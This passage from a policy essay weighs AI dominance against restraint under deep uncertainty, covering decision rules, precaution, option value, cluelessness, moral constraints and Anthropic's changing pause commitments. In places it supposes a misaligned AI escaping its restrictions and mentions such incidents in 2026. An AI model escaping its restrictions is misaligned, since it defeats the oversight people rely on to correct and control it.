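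RAND's analysts would use the scores mainly to look for a better strategy. Restraint does badly in case B when a rival is likely to take over. Suppose America holds back at first but builds up its defenses quickly if satellites show Beijing pooling China's computing power. If this caps the chance of domination by a rival at 25% and adds 1 to the expected loss, the worst expected loss is 30, well below that of either original strategy. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend adaptive strategies like this one in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The improvement depends on the warning arriving in time, and it may not if AI progress is very fast.

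### Whoever sets the ranges

Small changes at the ends of a range can reverse the result. If the highest chance of domination by a rival in case B is 43% rather than 50%, the worst expected loss under restraint drops to 36.2, and the worst-case rule favors restraint. If that chance is 53%, restraint's largest regret rises to 13.8, and even the regret rule favors dominance. Nobody has evidence about China that could tell 43% from 53%.

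The same thing can happen in case A. An AI company that trusts its own safety work might insist that catastrophe under dominance has at most a 15% chance, not 25%. The worst expected loss from dominance would then be 31.4, just below the 32 for restraint.

An interested party can shift a range more easily than an average. If nine advisers put the chance of Chinese domination at 20% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the average rises only to 23%, but the top of the range rises to 50%. The worst-case rule uses only the end of the range that makes a strategy look worst. A government that adopts this rule to guard against its own ignorance becomes more vulnerable to threat inflation, because a single alarming forecast can determine its choice. Discarding the highest and lowest forecasts would help, but it would also discard the forecast of a lone adviser who had noticed something real that the others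 had missed.

The choice of strategies to compare can also change the answer. Case B could also include a crash program against Chinese AI, with an expected loss of 24 if the chance of Chinese domination is at its highest and 40 if it is at its lowest. The program's largest regret is 17, so the regret rule rejects it. But it would be the best choice if the chance of Chinese domination were at its highest, so including it raises the largest regret of restraint from 12.6 to 15. The largest regret of dominance stays at 13.4, so the rule now selects dominance instead of restraint.

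Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts to use many models and to work out solutions with the people affected. Critics could then add futures and strategies that the original analysts left out. Participants could still argue for ranges that suit them, but they would have to do so in front of their opponents.

#### Risks that rise and fall together

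The calculations for case A let the two risks of catastrophe vary independently, so that dominance could be at its most dangerous while restraint is at its safest. This probably overstates how little we know, because if AI turns out to be very hard to control, the risk will be higher under both strategies.

Suppose the two risks rise together, from 5% under both to 25% under dominance and 20% under restraint. The expected loss from dominance is then higher by 4.4 at the bottom of the ranges and by 9.4 at the top. Restraint is better under every probability, so a government can choose it without a special decision rule. A government that wants to know how uncertain the choice is should therefore ask its advisers for a range for the difference between the two risks, because separate ranges for each can make the choice look far more uncertain than it is.

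### The precautionary principle

A popular answer to deep uncertainty in environmental law is the precautionary principle, under which a government should act against a serious threat before science has established it. The 1992 Rio Declaration adopted a mild version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A 1998 statement by environmentalists went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

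Applied to AI, the strong version of the precautionary principle appears to require developers to stop until they can prove their systems safe. But in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that this version forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Like Cheney's one percent doctrine, it can't settle a choice between racing and restraint when both are dangerous.

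Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and overlook the rest. They worry more about losing what they have than about missing a gain, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. Interested parties also exploit the principle, he says, as European farmers did against American competitors that relied more on genetically modified crops. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, lists homeland security and "even war" among the principle's possible applications.

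In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the precautionary principle by limiting when it applies. He drew on the conditions under which John Rawls thought it reasonable to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| Gardiner's condition | Does the choice between dominance and restraint meet it? |
|---|---|
| There are no reliable probabilities | Yes, for the differences in risk |
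| People care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Doubtful, since neither option guarantees much |
| The other options could end in ways that people can hardly accept | Yes, but so could the cautious one |
| The outcomes considered are realistic | Disputed |

These conditions answer Sunstein's objection in some cases. If a chemical is slightly cheaper than a safe substitute but might poison a river, a town loses little by using the substitute. The choice between dominance and restraint is different because neither strategy guarantees a tolerable result. Either could end in human extinction, so a rule that compares only the worst outcomes would rank them equally. A worldwide halt with reliable inspections would come closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions, at least for people who can live without the benefits of superintelligence, but the United States can't choose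 such a halt by itself.

The condition that outcomes be realistic is hard to apply without bringing probabilities back in. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says scholars of precaution all agree that far-fetched threats don't count, but someone still has to decide which threats are far-fetched. The incidents of 2026 made an AI that escapes its restrictions harder to dismiss, but people can still disagree about whether a permanent Chinese world government is realistic.

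*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that no single rule can capture what precaution means, and instead offers a few precautionary practices in navigation. The same seems true of AI. Checking a model before release, keeping a hotline to Beijing and spreading out data centers are precautions against different dangers, and no formula ranks them.

### Keeping options open

If nobody knows which strategy is better, it may be worth avoiding the one that can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about the environment in 1974. A country that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but can't get the valley back after building. In *Irreversible and catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein compares a government that delays an irreversible step to an investor who buys an option, which is a paid right to decide later.

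The invented example can show what such an option is worth. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe under dominance is either 5% or 15%, that the two are equally likely, and that a year of research would show which is correct. Expected loss under dominance is then either 21.4 or 31.4. The average is the original 26.4, so a government that has to decide immediately would choose dominance over restraint at 27.0. A government that waits could choose dominance if the answer is 5% and restraint if it is 15%. Its expected loss would be

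$$0.5 \times 21.4 + 0.5 \times 27.0 = 24.2$$

Waiting is therefore better by 2.2, even though dominance looks better than restraint on the current evidence.

Waiting may also let a rival gain an unbeatable lead during that year. The expected loss would then be 55, which is 40 for the rival's rule plus 15 for a 15% chance of catastrophe. Waiting remains the better choice only if the chance of the rival gaining that lead is below about 7%. If the research has only an even chance of producing an answer, the limit drops to just under 4%.

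Advocates of dominance who think a lead reinforces itself will say the chance is well above 7%. But if Anthropic is right that neither side can conclusively win, a year's delay is unlikely to be fatal. The argument for waiting is strongest when nobody is close to a decisive advantage and researchers are likely to learn something soon.

Dominance may be irreversible too. A country that has disabled its rival's AI industry, or given a few companies unprecedented power, may find it impossible to go back. In *Irreversible and catastrophic*, Sunstein warns that irreversible harms sometimes lie on all sides. Both camps can also claim to be the one keeping options open. Amodei argues that a lead gives democracies time to slow down later, but that option is worth something only if the leader would use it. His critics argue that an agreement would leave America free to race later if China cheats.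 For that to work, America would have to notice the cheating before falling too far behind.

Chip exports raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. America can't take back a chip it has sold to China. It can lift a ban on sales, but it can't undo the growth in China's chip industry that the ban encouraged. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find a similar tension in environmental policy. Pollution that builds up does lasting damage, but money spent on reducing it can't be recovered either. When the uncertainty is small, they find no simple rule for whether irreversibility favors acting early or waiting.

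Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls the payment for such an option a premium to "freeze the status quo". Competitors in the AI race can freeze the status quo only if they agree to stop. If only America pauses, its position relative to China changes every month.

### The case for a single probability

All of this would be unnecessary if rational people had to use single probabilities. Elga argues that they do, with two bets on some claim:

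| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Suppose someone offers you bet A and then immediately offers you bet B, and you know about both in advance. Turning down both would be foolish, since accepting both guarantees $5. A person who assigns the claim a single probability will always want at least one of the bets, because bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and bet B is attractive if it is above 40%.

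Now suppose you think the chance is anywhere from 10% to 80%. Under the most natural rule for ranges, you may reject an option unless it is better than the alternative at every probability in the range. Neither bet passes, so you may turn down bet A and then bet B, and miss out on a certain gain of $5.

A government could make the same mistake when it doesn't know whether China is racing for a decisive advantage. An inspection agreement is like bet A, because it helps if China isn't racing and does some harm if it is. A program of defenses against Chinese AI is like bet B. Officials who consider each proposal separately might reject the agreement because China may be racing and the defenses because it may not be, even though adopting both would have left the country better off either way.

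Elga considers several ways to repair the rule and rejects them all. One is to use the middle of the range, here 45%. But evidence too vague to support a probability of exactly 45% is also too vague to require someone to value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45. Another is to say that rejecting either bet alone is rational but rejecting both is not. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from bet B whether or not they turned down bet A, so their earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

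Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback of the rule but isn't persuaded that any rival rule is better overall. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga's case against ranges falls short. Elga also had to withdraw part of that case. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he concedes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule escapes the argument. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will accept both bets, because they will see that turning down bet A leads to turning down bet B and ending up with nothing, while accepting bet A leads to accepting bet B and a certain $5.

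But Elga also notes that the worst-case rule can require someone to pay to avoid information. Suppose you can bet on a fair coin, winning $15 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50. Before you decide, an informant who has seen the coin and knows whether China is racing offers to tell you whether it is true that either the coin shows heads and China is racing, or it shows tails and China isn't. If the informant says yes, heads is as likely as a Chinese race, which you put at 10% to 80%. If the informant says no, heads has a chance of 20% to 90%. In both cases the bet's lowest expected value is now negative, so under the rule you would refuse it. You should therefore be willing to pay almost $2.50 not to hear the answer. A government that followed the rule strictly could have a reason to turn away accurate intelligence.

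Ranges may not avoid the false precision that their supporters dislike in single numbers. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges are open to the same charge of arbitrariness. If the evidence doesn't justify choosing 15% over 16%, it also doesn't justify ending a range at 25% rather than 26%. This matters in Case B, where a few points at the end of a range decided the result.

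Elga gives governments a good reason to judge their policies as a package, but less reason to think that a single figure for the risk of catastrophe would improve their decisions. Replacing a range of 5% to 25% with 15% lets an official calculate an expected loss but adds no knowledge about AI.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think we know much less than this about the consequences of our actions. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), starts with a simple case. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few other people by seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. One of those children might become a dictator, but refusing to help could have the same result, and we have no reason to think either choice more likely to lead to it. These unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out when we calculate expected value.

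Greaves calls cluelessness complex when there are reasons to think that one action has better long-term effects, different reasons to think that the alternative does, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children from malaria, but they also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments don't mirror each other the way the two stories about the dictator do, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

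Mogensen concludes from this that someone who wants to do the most good may not be rationally required to donate to the nets rather than to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The nets save a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to give a sick child a special experience, such as a day as Batman's sidekick. But if the whole future counts, a tiny change in the chance of human extinction outweighs the lives saved directly, and nobody knows whether the nets raise or lower that chance. Under his maximality rule, an option is ruled out only if some alternative is better under every probability that the evidence allows. If the range of probabilities is wide enough, the rule permits either donation. He doubts that efforts to reduce the risks from AI fare any better, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims.

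The choice between dominance and restraint has the structure Greaves describes. One argument for dominance is that a leader with time to spare will be careful, and one against it is that a rival who expects to lose may attack. Nobody has a common scale for weighing companies' carelessness against Chinese generals' fears. In both case A and case B, the maximality rule allows either strategy. Greaves also considers a stricter rule, under which an action is permissible only if no alternative is better under any of the probabilities. That rule forbids both strategies, which is the same paralysis Sunstein finds in the precautionary principle.

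*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves can't separate the simple cases from the complex ones, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. Others think it is a smaller one, and Greaves grants that a skeptic may be right that each person should simply settle on a probability and act on it. Lewis (2023) develops this reply in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. On his view, a person can have a single probability and still admit that it is fragile, meaning that more evidence or thought might change it a lot. For example, an official could put the chance of catastrophe under dominance at 11% and expect a month of study to move it to 3% or 30%. If forced to choose now, the official would use 11%, but would have a strong reason to pay for the study first. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, uses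 Elga's bets to reject a newer argument for cluelessness.

Mogensen doesn't claim that the maximality rule is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations about charity, but doesn't know how to defend them without understating our uncertainty. An advocate of dominance or of restraint could honestly say the same about their preferred policy, but that is a weak basis for asking other people to accept a risk of war or extinction.

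Cluelessness is also worse for some decisions than others. Much of it comes from counting effects over millions of years, and a government that mainly cares about the next few decades has fewer effects to weigh. For such a government, some measures look good under almost any plausible probabilities. A hotline for AI incidents would cost very little, and it is hard to think of a realistic future in which being able to call Beijing during an accident makes war more likely.

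## Whether deep uncertainty supports fixed constraints

The worst-case, regret and robustness rules all choose a strategy by comparing consequences. Another response to deep uncertainty is to adopt constraints, which rule out some actions in advance and are not reconsidered each time a calculation favors crossing them. An army with a constraint against torture, for example, doesn't weigh the benefits of torture again for each prisoner. A government that can't tell what AI hegemony would lead to might accept a similar constraint against dominating other countries.

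### What the constraint would forbid

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined authorities who could stop a mob's rampage over a crime by punishing someone they knew to be innocent. A government that aimed to minimize violations of rights would punish that person. Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue a goal, so the authorities may not commit one violation even to prevent many. He left open whether a catastrophe could justify an exception.

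Nozick reasoned similarly about war. A country may strike first at a neighbor that is about to attack, but not at one that is only getting stronger and might attack some day, because growing stronger does no harm unless the neighbor later decides to do wrong. By this standard, China's progress in AI would not justify an American attack. A reckless Chinese project is a harder case, since a misaligned AI could escape without anyone deciding to do wrong.

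Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that having the power to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices is enough to dominate them, even without using it. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the kindness could end at any time. Pettit later applied the idea to relations between states. By his definition, AI hegemony counts as domination whenever the other countries have no effective check on the leader.

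A constraint combining the two ideas would forbid a leading AI power from coercing other countries, or from acquiring the power to coerce them without an effective check on that power. Neither philosopher held exactly this view. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, so he could accept some domination to prevent more of it.

| Action by a leading AI power | Ban on coercion | Ban on unchecked power |
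|---|---|---|
| Building better models and selling them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Defending its own networks and territory with AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusing to sell advanced chips | Allowed | Allowed, unless the buyer could then no longer resist coercion |
| Secretly sabotaging a rival's data centers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Threatening a rival's economy to obtain better terms | Forbidden | Forbidden |
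| Gaining the ability to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, and promising not to use it | Allowed | Forbidden |

A lead is compatible with both bans as long as the leader can't use it to dictate to others. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants is a borderline case, because the company expects it to bring "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. If China could refuse those terms and bear the consequences, negotiating them would be ordinary bargaining.

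### Three arguments from uncertainty

#### No contested probability

To keep a promise not to sabotage Chinese data centers, a government only has to know what its own agencies are doing. It does not have to know the probability of an AI catastrophe or judge whether the risk under dominance is above or below a break-even value.

Uncertainty alone can't justify adopting a fixed constraint against dominating others, because "never let a rival get ahead" is also a fixed rule that needs no probability estimate. A defender of the constraint also needs a moral reason to think that dominating others is worse than failing to stop someone else from doing so.

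The argument also supports a constraint against coercion better than one against unchecked power. Officials know when they are issuing a threat, but they may not know how large a lead in AI would let them dictate to China. Estimates of that lead are as contested as the risk estimates the constraint was meant to avoid.

#### Protection against one's own bias

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could work out the best action in every situation. He also imagined a "prole" with extreme human weaknesses, who has to rely on simple principles. Real people are somewhere in between. Hare thought they should reason like the archangel when they have time to choose their principles, and mostly follow those principles under pressure.

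Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, applied a similar idea to power in his essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that people evolved a tendency to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for their own benefit. If so, a leader's belief that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky limited the argument to humans, since a mind without this flaw might not need the rule that ends don't justify means.

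An invented calculation shows when such a rule pays. Suppose breaking the constraint would really be justified in 1% of the situations where a government considers it. The government recognizes 90% of the justified cases, but also wrongly sees a justification in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 situations, it breaks the constraint 9 times rightly and 99 times wrongly, so only about 8% of its exceptions are justified. If $G$ is the average gain from a justified exception and $C$ the average cost of an unjustified one, the government does better by never making exceptions unless

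$$0.009\,G > 0.099\,C$$

which means that $G$ has to be more than 11 times $C$. If the government saw false justifications in only 1% of the other cases, $G$ would have to be only 1.1 times $C$.

This argument therefore depends on probabilities too, but they concern the government's own record of error, which includes the missile gap and Iraq. Governments have much less evidence about superintelligence, so they can probably estimate their own reliability better than the risk of catastrophe. An advocate of dominance can still reply that $G$ is enormous if the exception prevents human extinction. That reply is weaker because a wrongly provoked nuclear war would make $C$ enormous too.

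Bias can also affect the choice of rule. A country that is ahead may favor a ban on sabotage, a tactic its rival is more likely to need, while a country that is behind may favor a ban on large leads. Hare's method works best if people choose the rule before they know which side it will help, but in AI they already know.

#### Rules that others can rely on

A rival can't rely on a promise of restraint that lasts only as long as the other side's private calculations favor it. To predict American behavior, Beijing would have to know Washington's estimates of misalignment, war and Chinese intentions, and how they might change. Beijing would have to take less on trust if Washington committed to a fixed rule. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a credible promise not to use a lead against China's independence made attacking less attractive.

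The benefit depends on whether compliance with the rule can be checked. Satellites can count data centers, and inspectors could count chips, but neither can show that a government won't use a cyberweapon it already has. In some cases, a ban on unchecked power is therefore easier to verify than a ban on coercion, although the government's own officials find the ban on unchecked power harder to apply. A rival could also exploit a rigid rule by doing everything short of what would trigger a response.

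### Constraints when the facts are uncertain

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that even absolute moral rules can't be applied without probabilities. They imagine a skier about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him, and nobody knows for sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong must still decide how likely the skier's guilt has to be before anyone may shoot him.

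Requiring certainty would rule out almost any act of defense. Suppose instead that shooting is permissible if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 5%. Two skiers now threaten two separate groups, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows shooting either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

$$1 - 0.96^2 \approx 7.8\%$$

so the rule appears to forbid shooting both. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), raised a similar problem for any theory in which one moral consideration always outweighs another.

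Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect individuals separately. Each skier has his own claim not to be shot, and shooting others doesn't change the 4% chance that he is innocent. The shooter therefore has no reason to add the two risks, and may shoot both.

The reply is convincing for skiers but doesn't help much with AI hegemony. Suppose America takes 16 measures, each with an independent 4% chance of giving it unchecked power over another country. Aboodi and colleagues could treat each risk separately if the measures affected 16 different countries, but if they all affect China, China faces a combined risk of 48%. A government that wants to respect the constraint therefore has to estimate what its chip controls, cyberweapons and military AI would do together. Only the ban on recognizable acts of coercion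 comes close to working without probabilities.

### Danger passed on to others

Keeping a constraint may leave third parties worse off. If America gives up the means to dominate China and China then dominates Taiwan, the Taiwanese suffer the consequences of a constraint they never agreed to. Nozick would correctly reply that the wrong is China's, but this doesn't protect the Taiwanese.

How much this matters depends on the probabilities. In the invented example, the chance that one side would dominate the others was 25% under restraint and 65% under dominance, so someone who only wanted to minimize domination would also choose restraint. If America's own chance of dominating others under the dominance strategy were 10% instead of 60%, the total would fall to 15%. The constraint would then forbid the strategy less likely to end in domination.

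The constraint allows America to arm Taiwan, defend its allies' networks and build AI for both purposes. The objection therefore applies only in cases where defense would fail but domination would succeed.

Doing nothing can also leave existing domination in place. People in Xinjiang live under a surveillance state whatever America decides about its own power. Within America, a government that avoids dominating AI companies may leave citizens subject to companies they can't control. Both situations count as domination under Pettit's definition, so a constraint on foreign policy addresses only part of his concern.

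### Supreme emergency

Many philosophers who accept constraints think those constraints have limits. Under threshold deontology, a constraint holds until breaking it would prevent enough harm, such as a million deaths. Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any such number is arbitrary, and that one more person in danger could turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one.

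Deep uncertainty adds a more serious problem. If expected deaths count toward the threshold, a one-in-ten-billion chance of losing $10^{16}$ future lives is enough, because the expected loss is also a million lives. Anyone who counts all future people can then claim that the threshold has been reached for almost any AI policy. The threshold therefore needs a separate requirement for how likely or how close the danger must be.

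Michael Walzer included an exception for emergencies in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and argued that a country may break even the rule against killing civilians if a danger is both imminent and exceptionally terrible, beyond ordinary defeat. Walzer thought that Nazi rule over Europe was terrible enough, and that Britain could perhaps justify bombing German cities while it had no other way to fight back. By 1942 the Soviet Union and America had joined the war, so the emergency had passed, but most of the bombing came later. Walzer's example is therefore a warning about exceptions, because Britain kept using this one after its justification had gone.

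A long-lasting AI tyranny would meet Walzer's test of gravity if it was as cruel as Anthropic fears. Imminence is much harder to establish. Forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough differ by decades. Even if Anthropic's early date is right, China would still have to take the lead, gain a decisive advantage from it and choose to use it. Walzer's reasoning excuses desperate measures against a danger that has nearly arrived, and a danger that still depends on several uncertain steps doesn't meet that standard.

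Waiting until a threat is imminent may not work with AI, however. If self-improving systems could give a country control within months, the danger might become clear only when it was too late to respond. An advocate of dominance can therefore reasonably ask for a looser test. But a looser test makes the decision depend more on forecasts and makes it easier for an interested party to claim an emergency. A contractor can say that China is about to pull ahead, or a laboratory that a rival is close to losing control. A country can even create its own emergency by racing, if that makes its rival race too.

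Nobody is well placed to check all of these claims. An outside evaluator could check what a laboratory says about its own models, and intelligence agencies could look for a Chinese national project. Members of Congress from the opposing party have a reason to look for exaggeration, but both parties support staying ahead of China. The UN Security Council can't act as a judge because America and China can each veto its decisions.

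### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had a constraint of its own until February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, linked each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

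Even then the policy contained an exception, and Williams and Freund trace its changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. These conditions closely resemble Walzer's two tests. The second version, from 2024, required only that another developer be about to pass one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so the danger still had to be imminent but no longer had to be catastrophic.

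The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The main reason given is a collective action problem, which is the third-party objection to constraints applied to Anthropic's own case. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

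Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in the announcement. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but that doesn't prove they are dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finish only after stronger models have appeared. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards. RAND had found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

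An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic removed the constraint because of a forecast about its competitors, and it conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen".

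Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

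They still came to see the change more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to keep a promise that won't hold. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Constraints with a trigger generally have this weakness, since a rule that may protect the decision from bias can shift that bias to the measurement that triggers it.

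#### What replaced it

Under the February text, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This delay lasts only until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second situation is when its competitors can all make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

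Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, based on the progress it expects. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the day before, the company wrote that its newest model did not meet the threshold on its own, "though this assessment is uncertain". The promise to delay probably still doesn't apply. OpenAI and Google are close competitors, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence of a significant lead. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when Anthropic itself expects carelessness to be worst.

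Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and it used that freedom on November 30. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) describes a pause in general releases. The forecaster Eli Lifland instead describes a delay to a training run, with other research continuing.

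The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding commitment. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause, but competitors and governments couldn't have predicted this delay from it and can't count on another.

### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In his September essay, Amodei sets a similar condition for whole countries. He wants companies in democracies to slow down together, but the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states, chiefly China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the passage and criticizes Amodei for raising tensions with the country America most needs to work with.

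If America and China normally advance at the same speed and China's pace doesn't change, America can use a 12-month lead to stop completely for 12 months, or to go at half speed for two years, before China catches up. How careful America can be therefore depends on an estimate of how far behind China is.

That estimate is uncertain. If the lead is six months, Amodei's limit rules out the extra year or two that he thinks would help most, unless America first extends its lead or China agrees to slow down too. He proposes to pursue both.

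The limit may be too strict. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) treats the lead in computing power as the important one, and America has about nine times as much as China. Parrack calculates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. America could then use up its few months' lead on safety and still pull ahead again. In Gan's simulation, the follower learns from the leader, so a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause.

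The limit may also be too loose. Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if China can steal or copy American models. Bauschard lists 12 areas in which a country might lead, from cyber defense to manufacturing, and points out that different countries can lead in different ones. Nobody can say how much slowdown a lead allows without knowing which lead counts.

Such a limit also gives people a reason to distort the estimate. Anyone who wants American companies to go faster can argue that China is close behind, and a cautious government may plan around the shortest plausible lead. A rule like Amodei's would have forbidden America to slow its missile program during the supposed missile gap, because mistaken estimates showed it behind when it was ahead.

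Suppose both countries follow the rule. China is behind, so it has no lead to give up and doesn't slow down. America may slow down until its lead is gone, and then neither country may slow any further. If America slows down as much as the rule allows, the result is the neck-and-neck race that the case for hegemony treats as most dangerous. America could keep part of its lead, but that shortens the slowdown.

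#### How it looks from China

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the same article that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the gap. The ministry has an interest in weaker chip controls, but the limit does give China very little assurance, because it never requires America to fall behind and doesn't restrict how America may use its lead.

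Some Chinese researchers reason the same way about their own work. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek who expects AI to match him at his specialty within a year. Liu keeps building it because other companies' models would advance anyway, which is much the same reason Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. He also doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

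Others object that Amodei would slow down too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins. By November, Amodei sounded more confident about America's lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argued that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

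### Exit conditions and outside judges

A government can take a middle course between an absolute constraint and a fresh calculation each time by adopting a constraint and stating in advance what would end it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that America pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under this proposal, America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead.

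Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The rule doesn't depend on an estimate of China's progress, so exaggerating the threat from China wouldn't shorten the wait, although it might persuade Congress not to adopt the rule.

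| Position | Starting point | What changes it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | A reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's February 2026 policy | Continue | Clear evidence of a lead, or safer competitors | Anthropic |
| Amodei's limit | Slow down | The lead runs out | Whoever estimates the lead |
| Lifland's proposal | Pause and negotiate | Talks fail and China is set on racing | The US government |
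| Amodei's waiting period | Wait 60 to 90 days | An agency extends the period | The agency |

Fixed waiting periods are easier to verify than the other proposals, but their effect is modest. Lifland estimates that the longer version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. He expects the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. His own proposal would do far more, but its exit condition is vague. An American government that wanted to resume could make demands China was bound to refuse and then declare that the talks had failed.

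A more precise exit condition would specify something outsiders can observe, such as Beijing pooling the country's computing power. Unlike Britain's bombing policy, the exit could also have a time limit, so that a government that resumed racing would have to show again after six months that the reason still applied.

It also matters who judges whether a constraint applies. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and the history of its pause commitment gives this view some support. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. This is a real check on what Anthropic says about its own models, but it doesn't cover the company's judgement of whether it has a significant lead, on which its promise to delay depends.

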